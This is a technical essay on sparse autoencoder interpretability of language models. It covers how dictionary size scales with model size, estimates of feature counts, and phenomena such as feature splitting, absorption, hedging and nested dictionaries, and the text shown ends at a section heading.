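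The choice of layer affects the results about as much as the choice of model appears to. Koriagin and colleagues measured FVUs between 0.287 and 0.319 at three layers of Llama, a range more than half as wide as the gap between the Qwen models. Zaher and colleagues found exponents between 0.12 and 0.23 for the whole error at three layers of Gemma 2 2B. Researchers usually match layers by relative depth, but a larger model may not reach the same stage of processing at the same fraction of its depth.

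### Can these results fix a growth rate?

Suppose that, over some range, the error is proportional to Nᵃ × n^(−s), where N is the number of parameters in the model and n is the size of the dictionary. To keep the error constant as N grows, n must grow as N^(a/s). If a is larger than s, the dictionary must grow faster than the model.

The Qwen comparison gives an estimate of a. The error rises by a factor of 1.26 while the parameters increase by a factor of 4.7, so a is about 0.15. There is no matching estimate of s for Qwen, but values from other models show how much depends on it:

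| Assumed s | Where it comes from | Growth exponent (a/s) | Latents needed if parameters double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Llama 3.1 8B, middle layer | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 0.12 | Gemma 2 2B, lowest of three layers | 1.2 | 2.4 times |
| 0.23 | Gemma 2 2B, highest of three layers | 0.65 | 1.6 times |

The estimate of a is also uncertain because it rests on single training runs at one layer per model. If the choice of layer shifted the gap between the two FVUs by 0.03 in either direction, as it could have in Llama, a would lie between about 0.06 and 0.23, and the growth exponent could be anything from about 0.3 to more than 2. These data therefore can't show whether the number of latents grows faster or slower than the number of parameters, even at a fixed k. An error floor adds to the uncertainty, because if the floor for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model is above 0.204, no dictionary at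 this sparsity could match the smaller model's error.

Much of what a better estimate requires already exists. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes SAEs for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each model, the residual-stream SAEs include four dictionary sizes from 16,000 to 1 million latents, three sparsity targets (10, 50 and 150 active latents) and four layers at matching relative depths, for a total of 240 SAEs across the five models. One could measure all of them on the same text, find how many latents each model needs for a given FVU, and plot that number against parameter count for each depth and sparsity. Plotting it against the models' loss would show how it grows with performance.

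McDougall and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout the collection, so the largest dictionaries may again be further from convergence. They also used Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of a dictionary to work on its own and can raise the error of the whole dictionary. A cleaner experiment would be to train ordinary SAEs to convergence on one family of models, with several runs per setting, and repeat the analysis with k fixed and with k growing. Researchers could also test whether the extra latents are extra features by counting how many respond to facts that only the larger model can reproduce.

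## How many features could a model hold, and how fast should that number grow?

Nobody knows how many features a large language model has. The best-known estimates are around a billion, roughly a hundred times as many as researchers have found with any published dictionary. In theory, a model could store far more than that. The number it can compute is much smaller, and under the assumptions of the main theorem, that number grows slightly more slowly than the number of parameters.

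### Estimates from what a model knows

In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah inferred from the missing San Francisco features that there are at least a hundred times as many features as the roughly 13 million the dictionary found, or at least about 1.3 billion. His reasoning was that each neighbourhood with its own latent presumably has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks of the kind Claude knows about.

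The argument depends on the model having a separate feature for each thing it has learned about. The model might instead represent a particular coffee shop by combining features for coffee shops, the neighbourhood and the words in the shop's name. It could then store information about many more places than it has features. The argument also applies a ratio from one city to everything else the model has learned. On the other hand, Olah suggests that some features may respond only to particular memorised passages, and there could be extremely many of these.

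Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept must be before a dictionary has a latent for it. They checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had matching latents, and compared this with how often each concept occurred in the training data. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent if it occurred roughly once in n tokens, where n is the number of live latents. For their largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. Michaud and colleagues point out that this fits their simple model, in which an SAE assigns its latents to features in order of frequency.

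By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If the residual stream has 10,000 dimensions, that SAE's encoder and decoder would together have 20 trillion weights. Olah thought features below some frequency might be impossible to find without far more efficient methods.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar estimate in 2025. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The 30 million probably includes dead latents, since the largest published dictionary for that model had 34 million latents. Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at a billion, so his estimate may not be independent of Olah's argument. He adds that bigger models are "more complicated still", but neither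 estimate includes a growth rate.

### How many directions fit

A short calculation shows how fast the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows with the number of dimensions, d. We can measure the overlap of two directions by the dot product of arrows of length one, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. If we pick directions at random by setting each of the d coordinates to either 1/√d or −1/√d, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the overlap of two such directions is above ε or below −ε with probability at most 2 × exp(−dε²/2).

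A set of F directions has fewer than F²/2 pairs. If F is exp(dε²/4), the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is therefore below 1, so at least one choice of directions has no such pair. For a maximum overlap of 0.1, this guarantees room for the following numbers of directions:

| Dimensions | Directions that are certain to fit |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 28,000 |
| 8,192 | 780 million |
| 16,384 | 600 million billion |

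Doubling the width of the residual stream, which is its number of dimensions, squares the number of directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) estimates that in Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52, so doubling the width multiplies the number of parameters by only 5.7. If storage space were the only limit, the number of features could grow far faster than the number of parameters.

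A model also has to read the features back, which is harder when many are active at once. Suppose 780 million features have random directions in 8,192 dimensions, and 100 of them are active at strength 1. An inactive feature's reading is the sum of its small overlaps with those 100, and is typically about √(100/8,192), or 0.11, above or below zero. About 2,400 inactive features would have readings above 0.5, compared with the 100 features that are really active. In 16,384 dimensions, the typical false reading falls to 0.08, and probably none would be above 0.5.

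The width a model needs depends on how its features are read. If k of F features are active, a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation can recover them exactly from a width proportional to k × log(F/k), provided the feature directions are suitably spread out, as random ones are. A single linear map that must be accurate for every combination of k features needs a width that grows nearly as k², according to work that Shi and colleagues review. In both cases F appears only inside a logarithm, so a given width limits how many features can be active at once much more than how many can exist.

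The quadratic requirement may apply more closely to transformers, because each layer begins by applying linear maps to the residual stream. But a real model can tolerate errors on unusual combinations of features, so it may need less width.

### How many features a network can compute

Before the residual stream can carry a feature, some layer has to use weights to compute it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a simple version of this problem in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. The network receives F features, each on or off, and has to compute the AND of every pair, which is whether both are on.

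The obvious way to detect when two features are both on is to use one neuron per pair. A neuron that outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it responds whenever at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both "French" and "poetry" then shows whether both features are on. If they are on, all these neurons respond. If they are off, only the few neurons connected to two other active features respond, so the average stays near zero.

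A single layer of width about √F, ignoring logarithmic factors, can make all pairwise ANDs of F input features readable, even when the inputs are in superposition. A layer of width d could therefore take about d² features and make about d⁴/2 ANDs readable, using about d² weights. That is far more features than parameters, but their presence is little evidence of what the network has learned, because a layer with random weights also makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. Later layers may use none of them. If any property that can be read from an activation counts as a feature, the number of features can easily grow faster than the number of parameters.

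Using the results in later layers is harder because errors build up. Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce these errors, and find that a deep network of width d can then emulate a logical circuit that handles about d^1.5 features at each step. Doubling the width multiplies the number of features by about 2.8 and the number of weights in each layer by 4, so features grow more slowly than parameters in this construction. The construction requires on-or-off features, with few active at any step, and it can fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

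The formulas also describe very large networks and leave out large factors. The simplest version of the single-layer result, in which each input feature has its own coordinate, includes the eighth power of a logarithm. Shi and colleagues point out that this factor is about 25 billion for a million features.

Hänni and colleagues also informally estimate that a model of width d can store and compute with about d² features, and suggest that dictionaries should grow in proportion to d². That would mean about 5 million latents for Gemma 2 2B and about 13 million for Gemma 2 9B. From the smaller model to the larger, the dictionary would grow by a factor of 2.4, while the parameter count grows roughly fourfold.

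### An upper limit from counting

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved an upper limit by counting how many tasks a network's parameters can specify. Suppose a network architecture must be able to output the ANDs of F pairs of inputs in any order, depending only on how its parameters are set. There are F! possible orders, and each needs its own parameter setting. Since b bits allow only 2^b settings, the parameters must contain at least log₂(F!) bits.

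This comes to about 18 bits per feature for a million features and about 28 per feature for a billion. Because the number of bits per feature slowly rises, doubling the parameters slightly less than doubles the number of features. If the number of layers and the number of bits per parameter are fixed, a network of width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features. This limit is nearly tight, since Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that computes F such ANDs with about √F × log F neurons in each layer.

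The limit still holds if the network is wrong on somewhat less than half of a chosen set of test inputs. It is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter, but as long as the task uses at most half of all possible pairs, the number of bits must still grow at least in proportion to F.

| Quantity | Growth with width d | Effect of doubling d |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly perpendicular directions | Exponential | Squares the number |
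| Weights in one layer | d² | 4 times as many |
| Features computed, Adler and Shavit's limit | d²/log d | Slightly less than 4 times as many |
| Features handled at each step, Hänni and colleagues' construction | About d^1.5 | 2.8 times as many |

The main assumption is that one architecture must be able to perform any task in a large family. The limit applies to almost all the tasks in the family, but a particular task may need far fewer parameters. Computing the AND of every pair is an example, because the pairs are fixed and the parameters don't have to specify them. A trained language model also computes just one function, so the limit might not apply to it. Adler and Shavit sketch a way to extend the argument to language models, based on the idea that training on differently shuffled texts produces different functions, but they don't prove it.

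The theorem therefore suggests that the number of features can't grow faster than the number of parameters if the model has to learn each feature separately. That probably describes many of the rare features in Olah's argument, because a model can't derive which coffee shop is on which corner from anything else it has learned. A model doesn't have to learn features separately if they follow from a general rule. A billion separately learned features would need at least 28 billion bits, which would fit into 1.8 billion parameters of 16 bits each if the model used every bit. So the estimates of a billion features are compatible with the limit for a model with several billion parameters.

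### Why better predictions may need ever more skills

These limits show how many features a model could have, but training might produce far fewer. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a model of how many separate skills or pieces of knowledge a network learns as it grows. In this model, each skill is either learned or not, and networks learn the most frequently useful ones first. The i-th skill helps predict a fraction of tokens proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the same power law that the simple SAE model assumes for features.

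Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that learning the skill reduces the loss on those tokens from b to a. After the network has learned m skills, its average loss is

loss = a + (b − a) × (total frequency of the skills after the m-th)

The total frequency of the remaining skills is roughly a constant times the integral of i^(−(1+α)) from m to infinity, which is m^(−α)/α. The amount by which the loss exceeds a is therefore proportional to m^(−α). Michaud and colleagues also assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a model with twice as many parameters learns twice as many skills. Researchers can then measure α, because it is also the exponent with which loss falls as models grow.

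For Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, the measured exponent was 0.083, excluding the largest of the seven models, which did not fit the trend. The table starts from a hypothetical model that has learned a million skills, with its loss above the minimum set to 1. The last column uses an exponent of 0.35, which Liu and colleagues cite for the Chinchilla models.

| Loss above the minimum | Skills needed if α = 0.083 | Skills needed if α = 0.35 |
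|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.9 | 3.6 million | 1.4 million |
| 0.8 | 15 million | 1.9 million |
| 0.7 | 74 million | 2.8 million |
| 0.6 | 471 million | 4.3 million |

With the Pythia exponent, the first reduction of 0.1 takes 2.6 million extra skills and the fourth takes almost 400 million, because the later skills are so rare that each one barely affects the average. With the Chinchilla exponent, the number of extra skills needed for each reduction also rises, but much more slowly.

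The two exponents differ so much partly because the Chinchilla fit includes a minimum loss, to account for the part of text that no model could predict, and the Pythia fit does not. Text does contain such unpredictable parts, so the Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 may be the better guide, though the two fits also use different models and data.

With either exponent, the number of skills is proportional to the number of parameters. This is an assumption of the model, so it isn't evidence about the growth rate. If rarer skills took more parameters, the number of skills would grow more slowly. Training data can also limit the number of skills. If a network needs a certain number of examples to learn a skill, the number of skills grows as the amount of data to the power 1/(1+α). With α = 0.083, twice the data gives about 1.9 times as many skills.

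Skills also differ from features, since one skill may use several features and many skills may share the same feature. The number of skills and the number of features grow at the same rate only if each new skill adds, on average, a constant number of new features.

### Do language models learn one skill at a time?

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly once they had enough neurons or data, roughly from most to least frequent. The average loss fell smoothly because it averaged over many subtasks learned at different points.

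The pattern was less clear in language models. The researchers measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss fell suddenly at one model size on some tokens, but fell at several sizes on most. That could mean that most tokens depend on several skills, or that there are no separate skills to count.

They also tried to measure the frequencies of skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways if it trained on them. Many of the groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Between the 100th and 1,000th largest groups, group size fell as rank to the power −1.24, whereas the Pythia exponent implies a power of −1.08.

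The researchers put the uncertainty of this slope at 0.2 or more, so the two numbers are compatible. But the measurement is also consistent with any α from about 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the loss above the minimum would take more than 10 million times as many skills if α is 0.04, and about 5 times as many if it is 0.44.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) derived a power-law distribution of skills from assumptions about how data clusters, which supports one of the model's premises. But Brill's theory suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. A larger network might then have a lower loss partly because it is better at the skills a smaller network already has.

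### The same features with less overlap

Liu and colleagues propose that larger models can improve without representing more features. They trained toy networks much like those of Elhage and colleagues, but controlled the amount of superposition with a training term that either shrinks the features' vectors or pushes their lengths towards one.

With weak superposition, the networks represented only the most frequent features, and the loss came from the ones they left out. This reproduces the quantization model, in which a wider network improves by adding features. With strong superposition, the networks represented every feature, and the loss came from overlap between the features' directions. The average squared overlap between directions in d dimensions is about 1/d, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss. This held for many distributions of feature frequency, but not for very steep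 ones.

For example, if a network stores 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 0.001. If it stores the same number of features in 2,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 0.0005, and the loss from overlap halves.

The researchers then examined four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final activation into predictions. The average squared overlap between tokens did fall roughly as 1/d. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as d to the power −0.91, close to the exponent of −1 in the toy networks.

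This is good evidence that language models store tokens in strong superposition, but weaker evidence about the total number of features, because a model's designers choose its vocabulary. Making a model larger doesn't add tokens, so the test couldn't have shown new features appearing. Shi and colleagues also note that the measurements concern the output matrix and don't establish what causes the loss to fall in the rest of the network.

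Even in the toy networks with strong superposition, the number of well-separated features grew with width. At width d, only about d²/2 features could have close to the smallest possible overlap, and the rest had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is below that limit in any model with more than about 320 dimensions. A billion features would need about 45,000 dimensions, far more than a small model has. If Amodei's estimate is right, most of a small model's features would be crowded together, and widening the model would separate more of them. With Chinchilla's relation between width and size, doubling the parameters would give only about 1.7 times as many well-separated features.

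Wider activations can be harder to reconstruct even if the features are the same, so the larger dictionaries that larger models need don't show which account is right. A better test would track individual rare facts across a family of models. If the quantization model is right, a small model should contain no trace of a fact it hasn't learned. If Liu and colleagues are right about features in general, the small model should already represent the fact, but too faintly or with too much interference to use it reliably. The gradual improvement on most tokens in the Pythia models fits the second account at least as well as the first. Larger models probably both represent common features more cleanly and add rare ones, but no experiment has yet measured how much of the improvement comes from each.

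## Are the extra latents new features or finer pieces of old ones?

Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary respond to things that a smaller one missed, while others divide up what it already covered. When researchers compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 small, most of the extra latents were of the first kind. Larger dictionaries also contain many latents that combine simpler ones. Nobody has measured the share of each kind in dictionaries with millions of latents.

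### One latent becomes three

Feature splitting is the replacement of one broad latent by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues traced an example involving base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. They trained dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same layer of their one-layer model. The smallest had a single base64 latent, which seemed to be active on every token of such strings. The middle one had three, which together covered the same tokens:

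- one mostly for letters
- one mostly for digits
- one for strings that encode ordinary text.

The third base64 latent was hard to identify until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The largest dictionary had many more base64 latents.

The finer latents reflect differences in what the model predicts. The letter and digit latents make mostly the same next tokens more likely, but the digit latent favors further digits much less than the letter latent does. This makes sense because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a second digit token rarely follows the first. The model has apparently learned this pattern, which the single broad latent did not show.

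A fine latent can draw on several coarse ones, so splitting doesn't produce a neat tree. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The one for machine learning text makes words like "dataset" and "classifier" more likely to come next, while the one for abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of the same set. If so, splitting would stop once the dictionary was large enough. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, concludes instead that in the limit of very wide dictionaries, the training objective leads to one latent for every ray in the data, meaning every set of activations that point in exactly the same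 direction. If ten million activations all pointed in slightly different directions, the best dictionary could have up to ten million latents, and collecting more text would add more. The number of latents would then describe the dataset rather than the model. Real dictionaries are far from this limit, and Dorrell assumes an encoder that always finds the best latent strengths, but the objective itself gives no reason to expect splitting to stop at the model's features.

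### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) separated new latents from finer versions of old ones by moving latents between SAEs, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

The test is to add one latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent captures something the smaller SAE missed. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covered that part of the activation, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

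Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers looked for a shortcut. They compared each latent's decoder direction with all the directions in the smaller SAE, using cosine similarity (the dot product of the two directions at length one). For GPT-2 small, they called a latent "novel" if its closest match was below 0.7. An earlier write-up, Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for the step from 768 to 1,536 latents:

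| Latents in the larger SAE | Error fell | Error rose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (similarity up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Similar to an old latent (above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note". The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.48 higher than the larger one's on tokens where this latent was inactive, and 0.77 higher on tokens where it was active.

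Novel latents make up 43% of the larger dictionary but a larger share of its growth. The dictionary gained 768 latents. If the 879 similar latents represent the same features as the 768 old ones, only 111 of the added latents represent those features more finely, and the other 657, or 86% of the growth, are new. Bussmann and Leask also give a general figure of about 35% novel latents, which would mean that 70% of the growth was new when a dictionary doubled in size.

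Some of this novelty comes from random variation between training runs. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7, so about 90 latents in a dictionary of 1,536 would look novel even without any increase in size. Subtracting them leaves a number of new latents equal to roughly three quarters of the growth in dictionary size.

The two kinds of latent also have different effects, with novel latents mainly reducing error and finer ones mainly increasing sparsity. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, but raised the average number of active latents from 35 to 53. Then swapping groups of old latents for their finer counterparts almost always reduced the number of active latents. In a TopK SAE the two effects interact, because when one finer latent activates in place of two old ones, another latent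 can activate too.

The same procedure worked on Gemma 2 2B, but the boundary between the two kinds of latents was at a similarity of 0.4 instead of 0.7. A threshold that works for one model therefore can't be assumed to work for another, which makes it hard to compare the number of novel latents across models of different sizes.

### Latents made of other latents

Some latents in larger dictionaries each resembled several old latents. Leask and colleagues explain this using coloured shapes. Suppose a model has six features: red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. A small SAE can use one latent for each feature and describe a blue square with two active latents. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination of colour and shape, and describe the blue square with a single latent.

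The combined latents have a lower penalty under either kind of sparsity. The number of active latents falls from two to one. Under the older penalty on total strength, two perpendicular features at strength 1 give a penalty of 2, while one latent along their sum gives √2, about 1.41. But the dictionary now has nine latents for the same six features.

The similarity threshold can also wrongly count a combination of known features as novel. The "blue square" direction has a similarity of 0.71 to "blue", just enough to count as a match. But an equal combination of three perpendicular features has a similarity of only 0.58 to each of them, so it would count as novel. Adding such a latent should usually raise the error, but only 29 of the 657 novel latents did, so this mistake was probably rare in the smallest dictionaries.

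To look for combined features in a larger dictionary, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The Android latent broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, the last of which seems less relevant.

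Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE. This is good evidence that large dictionaries reuse the directions found in small ones.

The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence that the model has no separate feature for Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what distinguishes one latent from another lies outside the shared parts. Bricken and colleagues also suggest that real features might share parts, because similar features should have similar effects on the model's predictions and therefore similar directions. An Einstein feature would then point partly towards "scientist" even if the model represented Einstein as a single feature.

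### Absorption

A larger dictionary can also make an existing latent less reliable. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied hierarchical features, such as "starts with S" and "the word short", where the first must be active whenever the second is. An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by switching off the "starts with S" latent on the word "short" and using the "short" latent to represent both features.

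Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short". Both have length one, they are perpendicular, and each feature has strength 1 when active. The activation for "short" is then f₁ + f₂. If δ is the degree of absorption, the general latent has strength 1 − δ on this token, and the specific latent's decoder direction is f₂ + δf₁. The rebuilt activation is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

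The δ terms cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for any δ. But the penalty changes with δ, because the strengths add up to (1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ.

| Degree of absorption (δ) | General latent on "short" | Specific latent on "short" | Sum of strengths | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the general feature occurs on 25% of tokens and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. Without absorption, the average sum of strengths is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30. With full absorption it is 0.25. Training therefore pushes δ towards 1. (This calculation lets the specific latent's direction grow longer than one. If all directions must have length one, its strength rises to 1.41 instead of staying at 1, and absorption still pays.)

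Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only with another, at the frequencies above, the SAE learned full absorption, even though it had exactly the right number of latents. One latent stayed off in some cases where its feature was present, and another represented two features. Dorrell derives a more general rule from the same kind of objective: in an optimal dictionary, no latent turns on only while another is active. An SAE therefore can't preserve a strict hierarchy, even if the model has one.

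The researchers then found the same pattern in a real SAE, from an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. One latent responded to most words starting with S but not to "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent had only about a fifth of the general latent's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, while removing only the part of it that didn't point along "starts with S" had no significant effect.

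To measure how common absorption is, the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect each starting letter from the activations. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words on which the usual latents for the letter do not activate and one other latent supplies the information. The rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and when fewer latents were active. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The measure probably understates absorption, because it misses cases where several other latents together supply the information or where the usual latents still activate, but more weakly.

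Width probably has this effect because a wider dictionary has more latents for individual words, and each one can replace a general latent on some inputs. Following the feature "starts with S" through the model then requires the general latent plus a growing list of exceptions. This may be why a larger dictionary doesn't reliably give a better latent for a known property. Leask and colleagues tested the best single latent in GPT-2 small on eight classification datasets and found that accuracy rose with dictionary size on some but not others. For the same model, Gao and colleagues found a general improvement on their 61 tasks.

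### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Narrow dictionaries have a different problem, which Chanin and other researchers named feature hedging in 2025. If a dictionary has no latent for one feature, it can reduce its error by mixing some of that feature into the latent for a correlated one.

Suppose the dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" (direction f₁) but no room for "short" (direction f₂), and that 20% of the tokens starting with S are "short". If the latent's direction is exactly f₁, the average squared error on these S tokens is 0.20, because the SAE misses f₂ on a fifth of them. If the direction is f₁ + 0.2f₂, the error is 0.8² on a fifth of the tokens and 0.2² on the rest, which averages 0.16. The mixture has lower error, even though it adds a little of "short" to every other S word.

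So the same latent can be wrong in opposite ways at different dictionary sizes. In the narrow dictionary, it includes part of "short" that doesn't belong to it. Once "short" has its own latent, that mixture is no longer useful, but absorption becomes possible. A latent can therefore differ between two dictionaries even if both describe the same feature of the model.

Hedging is difficult to rule out. In this example the encoder reads f₁ but the decoder writes f₁ + 0.2f₂, so one way to check for hedging is to compare the two directions. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, did this for an SAE on Pythia-160m and found a typical similarity of 0.94, which they took as evidence that hedging didn't explain their results. But the similarity in the example is even higher, at 0.98. A similarity of 0.94 is consistent with a coefficient of 0.36 on f₂, so the check would miss substantial hedging.

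### When do two latents match?

All these comparisons depend on deciding whether latents from two dictionaries are the same. Even SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights, or seed, don't learn identical dictionaries. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious measures of similarity can contradict each other. Two latents can have the same decoder direction but never be active together, like latents for digits and letters in an idealised split. Two latents can also have perpendicular directions but be active on exactly the same tokens.

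Comparing latents in pairs can also miss splitting. Suppose one SAE has a broad latent and another SAE splits it into equal pieces that share its direction but are never active at the same time. If similarity measures how the latents' strengths vary together, each of two pieces has a similarity of 0.71 to the broad latent, and each of four pieces has 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.7, the broad latent has two matches when it is split in two and none when it is split in four, although in both cases the pieces together are exactly equivalent to it.

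Suvorikova and colleagues therefore match the whole dictionaries at once, using a technique called optimal transport. It works as follows:

1. Give each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's energy, which is the total of the latents' average squared strengths.
2. Set a cost for moving weight from a latent in one dictionary to a latent in the other. The cost is 0 if their strengths always rise and fall together, and 2 if they are never active on the same token.
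3. Find the cheapest way to move all the weight of the first dictionary onto the second. (The researchers add a term that spreads the weight slightly, which makes the calculation stable.)

The result can show partial matches. Two SAEs for TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". Almost 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but the first latent made up only 55% of the second's weight. The second latent covered more, which a yes-or-no match would not show.

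The researchers applied the method to SAEs with different seeds for TinyStories-1M, TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For the smallest model, five SAEs with 64 latents had almost the same FVU, between 0.143 and 0.147, but divided up the activations differently. A stable reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee stable latents.

For the other three models, with 3,072 or 6,144 latents, they ranked the latents by energy. The strongest latents, which held half of the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the disagreement between seeds, while the weakest, which held a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. The latents that a larger dictionary adds are mostly rare and contribute little energy, so if the pattern holds at larger sizes, they are the least likely to reappear in another training run.

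Zhang and colleagues avoid matching individual latents by looking at families of concepts, such as fruit with its members apple, banana and pear. They ask when a dictionary should represent the members separately. Suppose k members are active on a token, and each consists of a shared direction of length one plus its own detail of length a. Separate latents rebuild the activation perfectly but cost λ each, or λk in total. A single shared latent costs λ but misses all the details, which adds an error of a²k. The shared latent is cheaper if

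λ > a²k/(k − 1)

With a = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 if two members are active and 0.28 if ten are. If only one member is active at a time, sharing never pays, because it saves no active latents. (Zhang and colleagues also call this merging "absorption", but here the specific latents disappear into the general one, whereas for Chanin and colleagues the specific latent takes over from the general one.)

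On artificial data, trained SAEs switched within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. In Pythia-160m, families that the formula predicted would merge more easily had decoder directions closer to the shared direction. For families that the researchers had not used to choose their measure, the correlation was 0.61 in one layer and 0.91 in another. They had dropped their preregistered measure because it depended mostly on family size. The result supports the general idea that the sparsity setting helps determine how many latents a family gets, but it doesn't show how many features the model itself uses.

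### Nested dictionaries

The main remedy for absorption is a Matryoshka SAE. Its training loss sums the reconstruction errors of several dictionaries, each containing the previous one. For example, the dictionaries might consist of the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000, and all 16,000. The early latents therefore have to reconstruct the activation without the later, more specific ones.

The two-feature example shows why this helps. Suppose the first dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent and the second adds the "short" latent. On the word "short", the first dictionary reconstructs only (1 − δ)f₁, so its squared error is 1 + δ². Absorption now adds δ² to the error and reduces the penalty by λδ, so the total loss is lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the SAE absorbs 5% of the general feature instead of all of it.

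But the first dictionary is also narrow, so hedging remains. If "short" makes up 20% of the S tokens, the best direction for the first dictionary alone would be f₁ + 0.2f₂. The best direction for the second dictionary would be f₁, because its latent for "short" can add f₂ where it is missing but can't subtract it elsewhere. If we weight the two dictionaries' errors equally and ignore the penalty, the compromise is about f₁ + 0.11f₂. In this example, nesting removes most of the absorption and about half of the hedging.

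Matryoshka SAEs have had encouraging but mixed results on real models. Zhang and colleagues report that they were the strongest type at moderate sparsity on SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes absorption. But nesting can raise the error of the full dictionary, and Peter and Søgaard found the latents of their nested SAE less interpretable than those of their sorted dictionaries.

Zhang and colleagues suggest another drawback of nested dictionaries. If the shared direction of a family always has its own latent, a specific detail is worth another latent only if a² exceeds the penalty λ. With a = 0.5 and two active members, details would drop out once the penalty exceeded 0.25, compared with 0.5 in an ordinary dictionary. This argument is heuristic, though it agreed with their simulations. It suggests that nested dictionaries may protect general features but lose more of the rare, specific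 ones that a very large dictionary is supposed to find.

### How one feature could take most of the latents

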